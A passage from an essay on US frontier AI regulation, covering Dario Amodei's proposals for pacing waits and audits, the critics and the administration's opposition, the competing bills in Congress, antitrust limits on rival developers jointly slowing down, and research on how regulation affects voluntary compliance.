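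- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed initiatives such as the White House Accord, but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments can endanger the public. Anthropic's own trial wait is 14 days, much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. The difference may show how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

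Critics doubt the plan is strong enough. thezvi supports the audits but worries that a company could meet the requirements with a report that reveals little. Representative Ro Khanna, quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), responded to Amodei's September essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

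Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely. Someone who doubts that they can has little reason to accept a slowdown in which companies still compete to build it.

### The case against it

The Trump administration prefers to let companies regulate themselves. It argues that heavy regulation, especially different rules in each state, would slow American companies in their competition with China. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to discourage state AI laws and seek a uniform federal policy, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

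The administration has also pressured states directly. AP reported that the administration sent the Utah Senate a letter calling one AI bill "unfixable". The bill would have required child safety measures, protected whistleblowers and made companies disclose risks. Its sponsor was a Republican who used to work at Google, and it had passed a House committee unanimously, but it died soon afterwards.

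The states mainly reply that Congress has not passed anything to replace their laws. The administration's conduct also weakens its case. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies, made without clear rules. A company that wants predictability might prefer a statute.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives an economic argument for David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. An audit costs about the same for a company of any size, so a large developer can afford it more easily than a start-up. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 per cent at one with $50 million. Sacks also questions whether METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

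Exempting smaller companies partly answers this objection. amuseonx explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that the strictest duties in the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But if the government licensed only a few assessors, long waits could still hold back a company that had just crossed the threshold. The exemption also does not address evaluators' independence.

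Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In November he wrote that safety rules should not weaken liability, and that a company should still pay for harm caused by its carelessness even if it had followed every rule. He thinks liability isn't enough by itself. A court can order compensation only after the harm, and no company could fully compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

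### Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, because evaluators would not need a licence and the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

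One argument for the weaker powers is that evaluators could start work sooner without a licensing system. Another is that a court could stop officials from punishing a company for political reasons, which is a reasonable concern after June. But a court hearing takes time, and by the time a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it.

| Proposal | Who would check developers | When the government could stop a model |
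|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | The Department of Energy | If the developer had not complied with compulsory testing |
| Frontier Act, July 2026 | Independent auditors, and licensed assessors for the very largest developers | If the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators without a licence | If the government showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
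| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | The government or testers it authorised, and embedded evaluators | If the risk was unacceptable or the safeguards did not match the model's capability |

Amodei's November principles go further than the draft Anthropic was circulating weeks earlier. But they describe an ideal law, and the company might accept a weaker one to get a law passed.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but as training becomes more efficient, developers can build dangerous models below it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

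The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the Frontier Act, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years but still let states regulate how people use the models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen were among the groups that criticised the proposal to override state laws.

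Trahan told Hendrix that she would override state laws only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, and that the time limit would force Congress to check whether the law was working. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum in most areas, with states free to go further. If Congress instead overrode state laws with a weak standard, developers would face less legal pressure than before.

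*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Their leaders have called for AI legislation, so developers have more reason to expect a federal law. But Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked developers on 3 September to negotiate a joint plan for pacing AI that outsiders could verify. They cited the speed of AI development and said that the plan should not replace government action. The sponsors of compulsory safety rules were therefore also asking for a voluntary agreement, although such an agreement might be illegal.

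### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival developers agree to delay new models, they restrict what customers can buy, much as carmakers would if they agreed to build fewer cars.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

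Support from the public or from officials doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining it. Millions of shoppers supported the Blue Eagle industry codes, but the codes were exempt because of a statute.

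On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press.

To win, the subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), alleging that companies acted alike isn't enough. Executives who praise a rival's essay have not obviously agreed to anything, and Anthropic decided on its own to delay its training run. Promises to admit evaluators also don't limit what a company can sell. A joint limit on the speed of training would be much easier to challenge in court.

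Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports Sacks's reply that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. That is true of a company acting alone, but Amodei wants competitors to slow down together. He asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would learn from such guidance what the government is likely to prosecute, but customers could still bring antitrust suits and, if they won, collect three times their losses.

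Rivals may, however, jointly lobby for a law. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Developers can therefore campaign together for a compulsory waiting period that they might not be allowed to agree on privately. If Congress imposed one, companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. This is a strong argument for legislation on pacing in particular, because pacing is the commitment a company finds hardest to keep alone.

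### When coercion helps

Research on pollution suggests that inspections support voluntary promises better than explicit threats do. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had committed to policing their own legal compliance. The plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through.

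Anthropic made its June undertakings under an explicit threat, so this research gives some reason to doubt how thoroughly the company will carry them out. But the plants that made commitments under threat may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The Commerce Department also kept its threat in place after Anthropic promised to cooperate.

Companies might also stop exceeding a standard once it becomes law, because they can point to the law as proof that they have done enough. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently began to treat lateness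 as something they could pay for. A $1 million fine could have the same effect on a company with billions in revenue.

Evidence from factories points the other way. *Enforcement and Over-compliance* (2008), by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, examined American paper mills, many of which discharged much less pollution than the law allowed. When regulators enforced the rules more strictly, even mills that were already well below the limit cut their pollution further. One likely reason is that discharges vary by accident, so careful operators keep them some way below the limit.

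AI developers have less reason to do more than the law requires when it only requires them to publish a document. A company either publishes its framework or doesn't, so it can't break the rule by accident the way a factory can exceed a pollution limit. Companies seem more likely to exceed the requirements when the law sets a measurable standard, such as a limit on how often a model's safeguards may fail.

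A law can also remove the threat of further legislation. In the earlier example, keeping a promise costs the firm 10. If a breach is discovered, public anger costs it 20, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a new rule costing 100. Suppose a disclosure law doubles the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.4 and adds a fine of 1. The firm's expected loss from a breach rises from 6 to 12.4, so it keeps its promise. But if legislators then consider the matter closed, the expected loss is 8.4, and the firm breaks its promise even though it is twice as likely to be caught as before the law.

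Legislators can reduce this danger with triggers like those in the Swiss research. The time limit in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have worked as a trigger, though three years is a long time in AI. A law could instead require a review after a serious incident, or after auditors find that several companies have weakened their frameworks.
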